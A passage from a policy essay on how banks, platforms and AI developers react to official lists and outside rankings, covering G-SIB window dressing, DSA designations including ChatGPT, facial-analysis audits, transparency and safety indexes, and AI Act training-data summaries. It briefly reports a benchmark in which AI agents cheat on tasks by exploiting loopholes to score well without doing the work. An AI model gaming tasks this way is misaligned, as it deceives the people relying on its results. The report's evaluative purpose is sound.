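In an invented example, a bank scores 235 under the Basel Committee's method, just inside the second-lowest bucket. The face value of its privately traded derivatives is one of thirteen indicators and makes up a fifteenth of the score. The bank holds €30 trillion of them, or 5% of a sample total of €600 trillion, which gives it 33.3 points. If it cuts that amount by a fifth before year-end, its share falls to 4.04%, its points to 26.9 and its total score to 228.6. This moves it to the lowest bucket, and if its risk-weighted assets are €1 trillion, it needs €5 billion less capital. The bank may not be any safer, because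 banks can cancel derivatives that offset one another, which reduces the face value but leaves their real exposure much the same.

*Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2022) found that systemically important banks reduce a range of activities at year-end, which lowers their capital requirements. The pattern is strongest among banks that gain most from a lower score and those that can most easily adjust their balance sheets. That makes an innocent explanation, such as a general lull in December, less likely. An earlier article by the same group, *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2018), had raised the possibility that involvement in capital markets makes the adjustment easier.

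Other researchers have reached the same conclusion with different data. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik found in confidential supervisory data that EU banks shrank at year-end. Berry, Khan and Rezende, at the US Federal Reserve, attributed American banks' lower surcharges mainly to a fourth-quarter drop in their derivatives indicator. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) uses data the Basel Committee collected from banks for its own impact study, and presents its evidence as causal rather than as a correlation with incentives.

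*Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* points out that window dressing by a few banks can change the capital requirements of all the others and put the wrong banks on the list, because each bank's score measures its share of a total. Customers also suffer if several large banks withdraw the same service in the same week.

The Basel Committee proposed fixing this in March 2024 by replacing most year-end figures with averages over the year, which a bank can lower only by staying smaller. An AI developer can't window-dress in the same way, because the training compute total never falls during or after a run. But it can still choose what to count, for example by leaving out the computation an older model used to produce training data. The banks' experience suggests that companies will adjust whatever the rule measures if doing so costs little, even when supervisors work on site.

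### MetLife goes to court and GE Capital shrinks

The United States also named companies that are not banks. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of regulators led by the Treasury secretary, and allowed it to place insurers and finance companies under Federal Reserve supervision. The council designated four companies: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric.

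The council named MetLife in December 2014, and the company sued the following month. On 30 March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer overturned the designation. She held that the council had departed from its own guidance by assuming MetLife was in serious trouble without assessing how likely that was, and that it had ignored the designation's cost to the company. MetLife's shares rose by about 5% that day, so investors evidently thought the duties outweighed any benefit to MetLife of being officially labelled important. The government dropped its appeal in 2018.

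In January 2016, before the court ruled, MetLife announced that it would split off much of its American retail business, citing the burden of regulation among its reasons.

The council designated GE Capital in July 2013. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business, about $200 billion of it, and then ask the council to remove the designation. The council removed it in June 2016, noting that GE Capital had more than halved its assets, relied much less on short-term borrowing and was less connected to other large institutions. Unlike the banks' year-end adjustments, these changes were real and lasting.

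It's hard to say how much the designation contributed to GE Capital's shrinking. GE Capital had nearly brought down General Electric in 2008, and General Electric had been shrinking it ever since, encouraged by shareholders who wanted the company to focus on manufacturing. The designation probably led General Electric to cut more, and sooner, than it had planned. Companies for which AI is a sideline are the AI developers most likely to follow that example. Aramco could give up large models and remain an oil company, whereas OpenAI has no other business to fall back on.

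MetLife's argument would be hard to apply to a model above 10^25 FLOP, because the AI Act presumes the risk and the Commission does not have to estimate its likelihood. The argument would be stronger for a developer whose model the Commission designates below the threshold, using the criteria in the annex, because the Commission then has to make a case about a particular model, as the council did about MetLife.

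### The Commission's other list

The European Commission already publishes a list much like the one Article 52(6) requires. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, puts its heaviest duties on "very large" online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about 10% of the population. These companies must assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, pay for independent audits, give researchers access to some of their data and help pay for their own supervision. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

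The European Commission's *Commission designates first set of Very Large Online Platforms and Search Engines* (2023) named 17 platforms and two search engines on 25 April 2023. The list was based on user numbers that the law had required platforms to publish that February, so it took about two months. AI developers have no comparable duty to publish; they report their training compute to the Commission privately.

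As of 24 July 2026, the European Commission's online version of the list had 25 current entries. Each entry gives the number of users and a dated record of the Commission's actions since designation: requests for information, formal proceedings, preliminary findings and fines. TikTok and Wikipedia both qualified on size alone, but readers can tell them apart because TikTok's record has eighteen items after its designation and Wikipedia's has none. The Commission could use the same format for AI models.

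Some platforms on the list changed their products after the Commission questioned them. On 22 April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok and threatened interim measures over a version of the app that rewarded people for watching videos. Within two days TikTok had suspended the rewards, and in August it made a binding promise. In cases that took longer, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, Temu €200 million in May 2026 and AliExpress €550 million in July 2026. X had been on the list for more than two and a half years when it was fined, so the listing alone had not brought it into compliance.

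### Arguments about the number 45 million

The user threshold has led to regular disputes, because companies count their own users and the legal definition of a user is open to interpretation. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million people who log in and 132.5 million visits by people who don't. Booking.com's entry on the list gives its total only as "above 45". Pornhub published a figure of about 33 million in 2023, but the Commission disagreed and designated it. Pornhub's entry marks its total as the Commission's own finding.

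Telegram, the messaging service, reported 41 million EU users in February 2024. Later that year it said only that it had significantly fewer than 45 million, the threshold for listing. The Commission said it was checking, but Telegram was still not on the list in July 2026. Outsiders cannot tell whether Telegram is really below the threshold or is avoiding it. If it is avoiding it, it is a better example of threshold avoidance than any in the studies of American factories.

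Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, took the Commission to court. According to RTÉ, it objected to being in the same category as Google and Meta, and argued that it was a hybrid that sold both its own goods and those of partners. Legally, only the partners' goods make it a platform. Zalando estimated from sales that about 30 million people a month saw the partners' goods, but the Commission counted more than 83 million. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025), the judges sided with the Commission because Zalando could not separate visitors who had seen partners' products from those who had not, partly because Zalando and its partners shared the same product pages. The Commission was therefore entitled to count everyone.

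The ruling makes poor measurement count against the company. If judges applied the same reasoning to training compute, a developer that could not say which computation went into which model would have to accept the larger figure, and would gain much less from keeping vague records.

Amazon challenged the law itself, arguing that the duties violated its freedom to do business, its property rights and the confidentiality of its information. The General Court rejected the case on 19 November 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the judgment, *DSA* (2025), the duties may be costly and may intrude on confidential business information, but preventing systemic risks justifies them. The judges also accepted that the legislature could treat any marketplace above 45 million users as a possible source of such risks. The AI Act makes the same kind of assumption about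 compute. An AI developer that asks the Commission to keep its model off the public list as a trade secret would start from a better position than Amazon did, because it could rely on an explicit clause in the AI Act.

Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, records that both disputes were unresolved in mid-October 2026. Zalando and Amazon had appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, and the Commission had also appealed in the Amazon case. Challenges by Pornhub, XNXX and XVideos were still pending.

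### The site that got off the list and kept suing

The Commission must withdraw a designation if a platform stays below 45 million users for an uninterrupted year, under the provisions reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*. The adult video site Stripchat is the only entry marked as withdrawn in the July 2026 version of the list. The Commission designated it in December 2023 and withdrew the designation on 27 May 2025, and the site's duties ended four months later.

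Stripchat's operator, Technius, continued its lawsuit. In November 2025, *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation* (Brandstätter, 2025) reported Technius's argument that new user figures proved the site should never have been listed. Article 19, a free-speech organisation that intervened on the Commission's side, argued in *EU Court of Justice* that the Commission has a responsibility to investigate attempts to avoid designation. The keywords in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) indicate that the General Court accepted that Technius still had an interest in the case, but the court ruled against it on 14 October 2026.

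Stripchat no longer carries the label but is paying lawyers to have it erased, so it must think the label did harm or still does. Reputation may be one reason. Money is probably another, because the Commission opened proceedings against Stripchat the same day it removed the label, and issued preliminary findings in March 2026.

The rule on withdrawal also explains why nobody has reported year-end window dressing among platforms. Platforms report their average traffic over six months, and a brief dip doesn't get them off the list. A model's training compute never falls, so AI models can't leave a list this way.

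### ChatGPT joins the list

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, and also designated the platforms Reddit and Roblox. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot designated under the Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). Its new duties apply by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

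The designation is based on the number of users, not on capability. In October 2025, OpenAI reported 120.4 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function. For the six months to March 2026 it reported 159.1 million, more than three times the threshold. The Commission took about ten months to act on the October figure, which nobody disputed, so a list of dangerous AI models may also be slow to appear.

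The scope of ChatGPT's DSA designation is less clear. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that many conversations with ChatGPT never search the web, and that the chat function may or may not count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. They expect the practical gains to come from outsiders, because approved researchers will be able to request data on systemic risks from OpenAI and the company will have to publish a register of the advertisements it shows. An entry in the AI Act's list would not give researchers this access or require an advertisement register.

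The choice of label mattered to OpenAI as well. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have come with a safe harbour, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post. A designation can thus bring a benefit unrelated to status, and companies may contest which list they are on as hard as whether they should be listed.

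The regime had already reached AI through a listed platform. X was on the list, so the Commission could open an investigation into X's chatbot Grok in January 2026 without first deciding whether Grok itself qualified for listing.

### The name without the duties

Almost none of this evidence separates the effect of publishing a name from the effect of the rules that come with it. Banks that shrank in December were avoiding a capital charge, GE Capital was escaping Federal Reserve supervision, and Zalando and Amazon were fighting duties that would have been just as burdensome if the Commission had notified them in secret. Moenninghoff and colleagues come closest to separating the two, by treating the announcement of rules and the naming of banks as different events, but they measure the reaction of investors, not managers.

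Researchers could use the Digital Services Act to study the effect of being named separately from the effect of the duties that follow. The Commission publishes a name at once, but the duties begin four months later, so from September to December 2026 ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox are publicly listed without yet having to comply. Any change in how customers, journalists or investors behave in those months would be a response to the name. The companies' own conduct is harder to interpret because they are preparing to comply in January. Three services are also a small sample, and ChatGPT was already well known in August, before it was listed.

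Being named had a measurable value for the banks because the governments behind the FSB would pay for any rescue. Their list of banks that must not fail therefore indicated which banks they would save. The AI Act's list gives no such indication. The Commission would be certifying that a model could do great harm through its normal operation, and the developer's bankruptcy would not reduce that danger much or give a government a reason to rescue the developer. The Commission also lacks the money to rescue an American or Chinese company.

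Developers might still come to expect public support for other reasons. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a US government backstop for the company's spending on chips, then withdrew it the same day. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, responded that there would be no federal bailout, because other frontier companies would replace any that failed. A government that considered its leading developer irreplaceable might respond differently. Mistral, the only EU company in Epoch AI's table, could cite its place on an official list when asking for public money. If lenders or insurers began to count on such support, listed developers would bear less of the cost of their own failures, and the list would make them less careful. The bank rules counter this problem by making listed banks hold more capital, but the AI Act has no such requirement.

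Platforms are a better guide than banks to what a listing is worth to a company when it creates no expectation of a government rescue. The European Commission's designation of Zalando as a very large online platform led nobody to expect that a government would save it. The designation did not make borrowing cheaper for Zalando, and the company went to court to have it removed.

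## What AI developers did after outsiders tested or ranked them

Banks and platforms on official lists faced new duties as well as publicity. Since 2018, researchers and non-profit groups have tested, scored and ranked AI companies by name without the power to impose duties. Their work better shows what publicity can do on its own, and it concerns AI developers directly. However, most of these rankings score something a company can improve, and the EU's list will not.

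### Three companies named, two left out

Facial-analysis software guesses facts about a person, such as gender or age, from a photograph of their face. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) could tell men from women. It used photographs of members of parliament, 46% of whom had darker skin, because some of the collections researchers normally used contained as few as 5% darker-skinned people. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, while for darker-skinned women it ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%, according to the project's website, MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*.

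The auditors borrowed their publication procedure from computer security, where people who find a flaw warn the manufacturer before telling the public. They sent the companies the results on 19 December 2017. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018.

In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the same test on the three named companies and added Amazon and a small company called Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

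| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, Aug 2018 | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, Aug 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | about 34% | about 4% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |
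| Kairos | No | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |

Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so a proper difference-in-differences comparison is impossible. Perhaps all facial-analysis software was improving quickly, and the named companies would have improved anyway. The figures make that unlikely, at least for Amazon. The smallest improvement on darker-skinned women among the named companies was 17.7 percentage points. If Amazon had improved by as much, its error rate would have started at about 49%, about the same as random guessing. The sample is only five companies, and the auditors did not choose at random which to name first.

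IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. Neither had to, so the audit was probably part of the reason for the changes.

The timing suggests that public naming was only part of the pressure. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the results and two weeks after the newspaper article, so it must have begun work while the results were still private. Microsoft and Face++ took about 190 days. The companies had learned of a fault that at least some of them had probably not measured, and they knew the public would soon learn of it too. The study cannot show whether a private letter with no publication date would have been enough.

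IBM published its own error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. A customer who needed an answer for every face would have seen about five times as many mistakes. The auditors had kept their photographs private, so companies could not train on them, but a company that reports its own results can still choose which answers to count.

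### Good at the audited task

In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) looked at what had happened to performance on tasks that earlier auditors had not tested. In October 2019 they tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, which no audit had covered, on photographs of 80 celebrities. For each product, they measured the gap in accuracy between the groups of people it handled best and worst.

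On gender, the gap was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, but 19.1 for Clarifai. Amazon's gap had been 31 points in 2018, when it was in the unnamed group. The follow-up study then named it, and Amazon released a new version. The two tests used different photographs, and celebrities may be easier to classify than politicians, but Clarifai was tested on the same celebrities and still did badly.

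When guessing age, Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of about 29 points, and both did worst on darker-skinned women. Clarifai had a smaller gap, 11 points, but its guesses were within eight years of the right age only slightly more than half the time. Raji and colleagues think audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks on which auditors have publicly tested them. Age may also be harder to guess, and the age gap could have been narrowing too, since nobody had measured it before.

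The surgeons who turned away very ill patients improved their figures without treating anyone better. The facial-analysis companies made their products more accurate, but apparently only in the areas that had been tested. Raji and colleagues suggest auditing how a company works as well as its results. They cite research from Australia and Malaysia, where companies paid more of their taxes after auditors began examining their procedures instead of only reading their submitted accounts.

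The search for better figures also led IBM to use photographs of people without asking them. It built a collection of faces from the website Flickr to make its software more accurate on a wider range of people.

In 2019 a US government study of 189 facial-recognition algorithms found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. In June 2020, after large protests over racial justice in the United States, IBM left the facial-recognition market, Amazon paused sales to the police for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until Congress passed a law. Campaigners and politicians had been quoting *Gender Shades* in their letters for two years, so the audit probably helped bring about these decisions. The companies had fixed the fault soon after the audit, but it took a mass movement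 to get them to give up sales.

The fault was also a convenient one to fix. More varied training photographs reduced it within months, and the products became more accurate overall.

### Scoring companies on what they publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers of foundation models (also called general-purpose models) on how much they tell the public. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each, covering how a company built its model, the model itself and how people use it. For example, a company earns one point for disclosing the training compute and another for naming the outsiders who tested the model before release. Two researchers score every indicator independently, and the company can then dispute the result.

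| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies filed reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 | Seven companies filed reports; the researchers searched for the other six |

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose by 21 points in the seven months between its first two editions. The eight companies in both editions all improved, by 19 points on average, although AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI only one. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Several published their training compute for the first time, and some set up internal procedures for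 preparing their transparency reports.

This is good evidence that the Index got companies to publish things, because the new facts appeared in reports that they wrote for it. It is weaker evidence that the ranking itself had this effect. The researchers asked each company 100 specific questions and spent months talking to its staff. A company that had never thought to publish a fact, and had no reason to hide it, only needed to be asked. Some of the new facts were also easy to give, as when several companies earned points by clarifying that they did not use human workers to create training data.

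Eighteen months later the average had fallen almost to its starting level, but the criteria had changed. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were revised and only nine were unchanged. The researchers had deliberately made some of them stricter. Under the old rules, for instance, a company could earn a point for describing its model as capable of "text generation". Stanford University (2025) advises readers to consider the new criteria when comparing the scores.

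In addition, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the Index for the first time in 2025, with scores averaging between 21 and 22. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, so their inclusion accounts for roughly half of the fall in the average.

Some of the remaining fall in scores looks like a real loss of transparency. Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, while Amazon lost two and Google six. Mistral did not file a report in 2025, and companies usually score lower when researchers have to search for the information themselves. Meta did file one, as did Amazon and Google, so this does not explain its fall. The new indicators may have suited Meta badly, but its score fell so much more than Amazon's and Google's that it had probably become more secretive.

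The clearest drop in disclosure concerns training compute, the figure that matters most for the EU's list. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train its flagship model, along with the energy used and carbon emitted. In 2025 it disclosed none of these. It is very unlikely that AI21 was trying to avoid the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since its 2024 figure was about a seventeenth of that. It did not have to explain the change, and Wan and colleagues give no reason for it. By 2025 the developers thought to use the most compute disclosed the least about it, and only IBM and Writer, which both sell to businesses, disclosed the compute used in their final training runs.

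### Comfortable in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, scored in the middle of the Index in 2025. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a humiliatingly low score but gain little from a high one. Changes since the first edition fit this explanation. Amazon's score rose from 12 in the first edition, the lowest in the Index's history, to 39 in 2025. Among the six companies included in every edition, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last.

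Five companies are too few to settle the question. They also have other things in common that could produce similar scores, such as copyright lawsuits over their training data, which give them a reason to say little about it. Still, the pattern fits poorly with the unravelling argument, according to which a company in the middle will keep disclosing so that buyers don't mistake it for a worse one. Apparently buyers either don't assume that a company that discloses less is worse, or don't read the Index.

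Companies can also refuse to take part. The researchers contacted 23 developers for the 2025 edition, and only seven filed reports, half as many as the year before. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency did not suit a company that sells to other businesses. But the top three scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to other businesses, and IBM advertises its trustworthiness. The researchers scored six companies without their cooperation but left out the ten others that had declined or not replied, so those ten avoided a low score.

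The Index did affect what companies disclose about one subject close to safety, how they protect their models from theft. An earlier review of voluntary promises to the US government had found that 11 of 16 companies published nothing about this. In the 2025 Index, eight of 13 disclosed their measures, and Wan and colleagues attribute some of these disclosures to the Index. Even Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information, were among the eight. However, nobody has shown that the protections themselves improved.

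Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists the December 2025 edition as current, and no 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A new edition with the same indicators would be a much better guide to whether companies are becoming more secretive.

### Grading companies on safety

Transparency is only loosely related to safety, since a company can be open about careless work. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has tried to grade safety directly. Its staff collect evidence on each company and send out a questionnaire. A panel of seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gives each company letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The overall score is the average of the six grades, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth zero.

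The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) kept 35 indicators from the winter 2025 edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use. Comparing these two editions is therefore more reliable than comparing editions of the Transparency Index.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score | Answered the 2026 questionnaire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
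| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

Small differences in score deserve little weight. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and one reviewer changing their mind could have made up the difference. The five companies that answered the questionnaire also took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more evidence of good practice, and taking part is itself one of the indicators.

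Meta rose the most, from sixth place to fourth, after it published a more detailed safety framework, a document in which a developer explains which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The ranking may not have prompted this change, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also updated their frameworks, and all five companies faced legal deadlines in the EU and the United States. No company appears to have said publicly that a grade in the Index led it to change a practice.

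xAI went the other way, falling from fourth place to seventh. It also failed to return the questionnaire, for the first time since the Index began. This could be strategic opacity by a company that expected a bad grade, though a company that had lost interest in safety would behave the same way.

The Index has also not stopped its best performers from breaking promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each pledged to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger levels. All four have since weakened or dropped the pledge, and some now make it depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic still kept its overall grade of C+ and its first place. Because the leading companies all backed away from their pledges, none lost its position. A ranking does little to discourage this if readers mainly notice who is ahead of whom.

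The pause pledge is a much harder test than the facial-analysis fault. A company that keeps the pledge could lose its place at the frontier, while getting a C instead of a C+ does it almost no harm. This is what one would expect from the races Armstrong and colleagues describe, in which closely matched teams give up safety to stay ahead.

### Scoring the frameworks

In December 2025 researchers published a study that scored the safety frameworks twelve companies had issued after a 2024 international summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

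The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best current practice of its peers on every criterion. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use. Low scores are partly to be expected, since AI companies have not had the decades that aviation and nuclear power have had to write their rules.

Because the study scored the documents only once, it can't show whether companies responded. Even a second round would need careful reading, because the scores measure what the documents commit a company to, and commitments are easier to add than to keep. The retreat from the pause pledges shows that a written commitment may mean little. A better test would be whether a company delayed or restricted a model because its framework required it to.

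### Rankings too new to have done anything

Two more rankings appeared in the second half of 2026. The Systemic Risk Index, from the group EuroSafeAI, grades developers on the four kinds of systemic risk in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 19 public benchmarks, rewording the questions to catch models that had memorised the originals.

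Their website lets readers decide how much a model's capability should count against it. If s is the model's safety score in the tests and c is its capability, both out of 100, the overall score is s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, where the reader picks a w between 0 and 1. Suppose one model behaves well and is very capable (s = 80, c = 70), and another behaves less well and is weaker (s = 60, c = 40). The first ranks higher at w = 0, where only safety counts (80 to 60), and lower at w = 1, where only capability counts (30 to 60). The ranking reverses at a w of about 0.3.

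The EU's list in effect sets w to 1, so a developer could top a safety ranking and still be on the list for the same model.

Rankings that measure different things also let companies choose which to quote. xAI came third of nine developers in EuroSafeAI's ranking, with a C+, and seventh in the Future of Life Institute's, with an F. Both could be right, because EuroSafeAI tests models and the Future of Life Institute judges companies. But a customer who saw only the first ranking would think much better of xAI than one who saw only the second, and bad publicity has less effect when a company can point to a better grade from someone else.

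On 1 December 2026 the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by exploiting a loophole to get a high score without doing the work. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

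The tracker has some of the features that made the facial-analysis audit effective. It names companies, gives each a score it can improve, and keeps the test questions private. The press noticed within days (Cawley, 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*), but a ranking less than a week old can't have changed how anyone trains a model. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Gray Swan dates its report on Neon to 18 November, before the tracker launched. So if Google's rates keep falling, some of the improvement will have begun before the tracker.

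### What publicity has moved so far

Companies publicly named in an audit have fixed a specific fault, and two referred to the audit when they announced their new versions. Companies have also published information that researchers requested, although some later stopped. There is no good evidence that a voluntary ranking has led an AI developer to hire more safety staff, test for longer, delay a release or keep a promise that had become expensive.

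Part of the reason may be that rankings are too weak to make developers delay a release. The fixes that companies made were cheap, and in the case of facial analysis they also improved the product, whereas delaying a release is expensive and has no such benefit. The rankings are also badly designed for detecting an effect. Raji and Buolamwini could compare companies that an audit had named with others that it had not, but the *AI Safety Index* grades nearly every leading developer, which leaves no comparison group, and each edition coincided with new laws and new models. To find out whether ranking works, a researcher could test a larger group of developers in private and publish the results for a randomly chosen half six months before the rest.

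Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part in the latest Transparency Index. An official list would make such absences easier to notice. A developer cannot simply decline to be on the Commission's list, so readers could see which listed companies were missing from a ranking.

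## What AI developers did when a law required them to publish

Apple and Nvidia declined to take part in the Transparency Index, which was voluntary. Some governments have since required AI developers or businesses that use AI to publish certain documents, but researchers who looked for these documents often found none.

A company that publishes no document may be refusing to comply, or it may believe that the rule does not cover it. A company that does publish can still do the minimum, filling in every heading with little useful information. The difference between these cases matters for the EU's list, because a fine is a sensible response to refusal but a poor one to a badly written rule.

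### Summaries of training data

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including those without systemic risk, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Copyright holders and others need this summary to enforce their rights. The Commission's AI Office published a six-page template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. The template covers public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data, and synthetic data generated by other AI models. There was no penalty for failing to publish until August 2026.

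At first the largest developers mostly carried on as before. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty to publish began, and Google and Mistral released major models later that year. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reprints what the three companies wrote about the models' training data. OpenAI wrote one sentence, which mentioned public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users and the company's own trainers. All three companies had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, so they had acknowledged the duty in writing.

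In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for public summaries of training content from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They used search engines and AI search tools, and read the developers' legal pages and technical reports. Other developers had published four summaries, and Microsoft had posted a document that resembled the summary template but did not present it as a summary.

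Blankvoort and colleagues graded these five documents with 242 weighted checks, each scored 1, 0.5 or 0. The transparency grade covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade covers whether a reader can find and understand it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
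| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft answered the question of whether it had trained on public data by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The grades cannot show whether the documents' contents are true. They also exclude questions that don't apply, which favours developers with simple data, such as Bria, which used only licensed material and so had little to explain. The second evaluator reviewed the first one's scores without grading separately, so their lack of disagreement is weak evidence that the grades are reliable.

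In January 2026, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements, while Mistral did not respond. That answer would have been fair in August 2025, when developers had had only nine days' notice of the template, but it was weaker five months later, when much smaller teams had filled in the same form. Tech Policy Press draws the same contrast. Open Future suggests that each large developer was waiting for another to go first, and that none wanted to show how similar their training data were, since all of them use more or less everything that is publicly available.

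Five days after the AI Office gained its powers, AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group behind the January search, published a new count in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The group found 39 summaries, graded 38 of them, and judged that 20 models lacked one. By then Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI had each published at least one, most likely because of the prospect of fines, although they had also had a year to learn the form. The two figures don't give a compliance rate, because the 39 are documents, some covering several models, while the 20 are models.

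The average summary earned a C for transparency and between a C− and a D for usefulness. Finding the summaries took considerable manual work. The group came across Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's pages more or less by accident, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the edition, and none listed the websites it had crawled, although the template calls for this. Google covered a whole family of models with one document. A newspaper still can't find out whether a particular model was trained on its articles. This minimal compliance fits the argument in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) that rules of this kind take too little account of research on which disclosures work.

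Some of the gaps may be lawful. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. One summary is enough if Sol is only a slightly modified version of Luna, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is. The gaps among Chinese developers are harder to justify. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had all released models recently, but the group could find a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax.

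The Commission can sort these cases by sending formal requests. Virkkunen told Euractiv in late August that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the form or had ignored informal questions about copyright. If a developer doesn't answer a formal request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine it for not responding. After that, a company can hardly say that it didn't know the rule applied.

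### California's published promises

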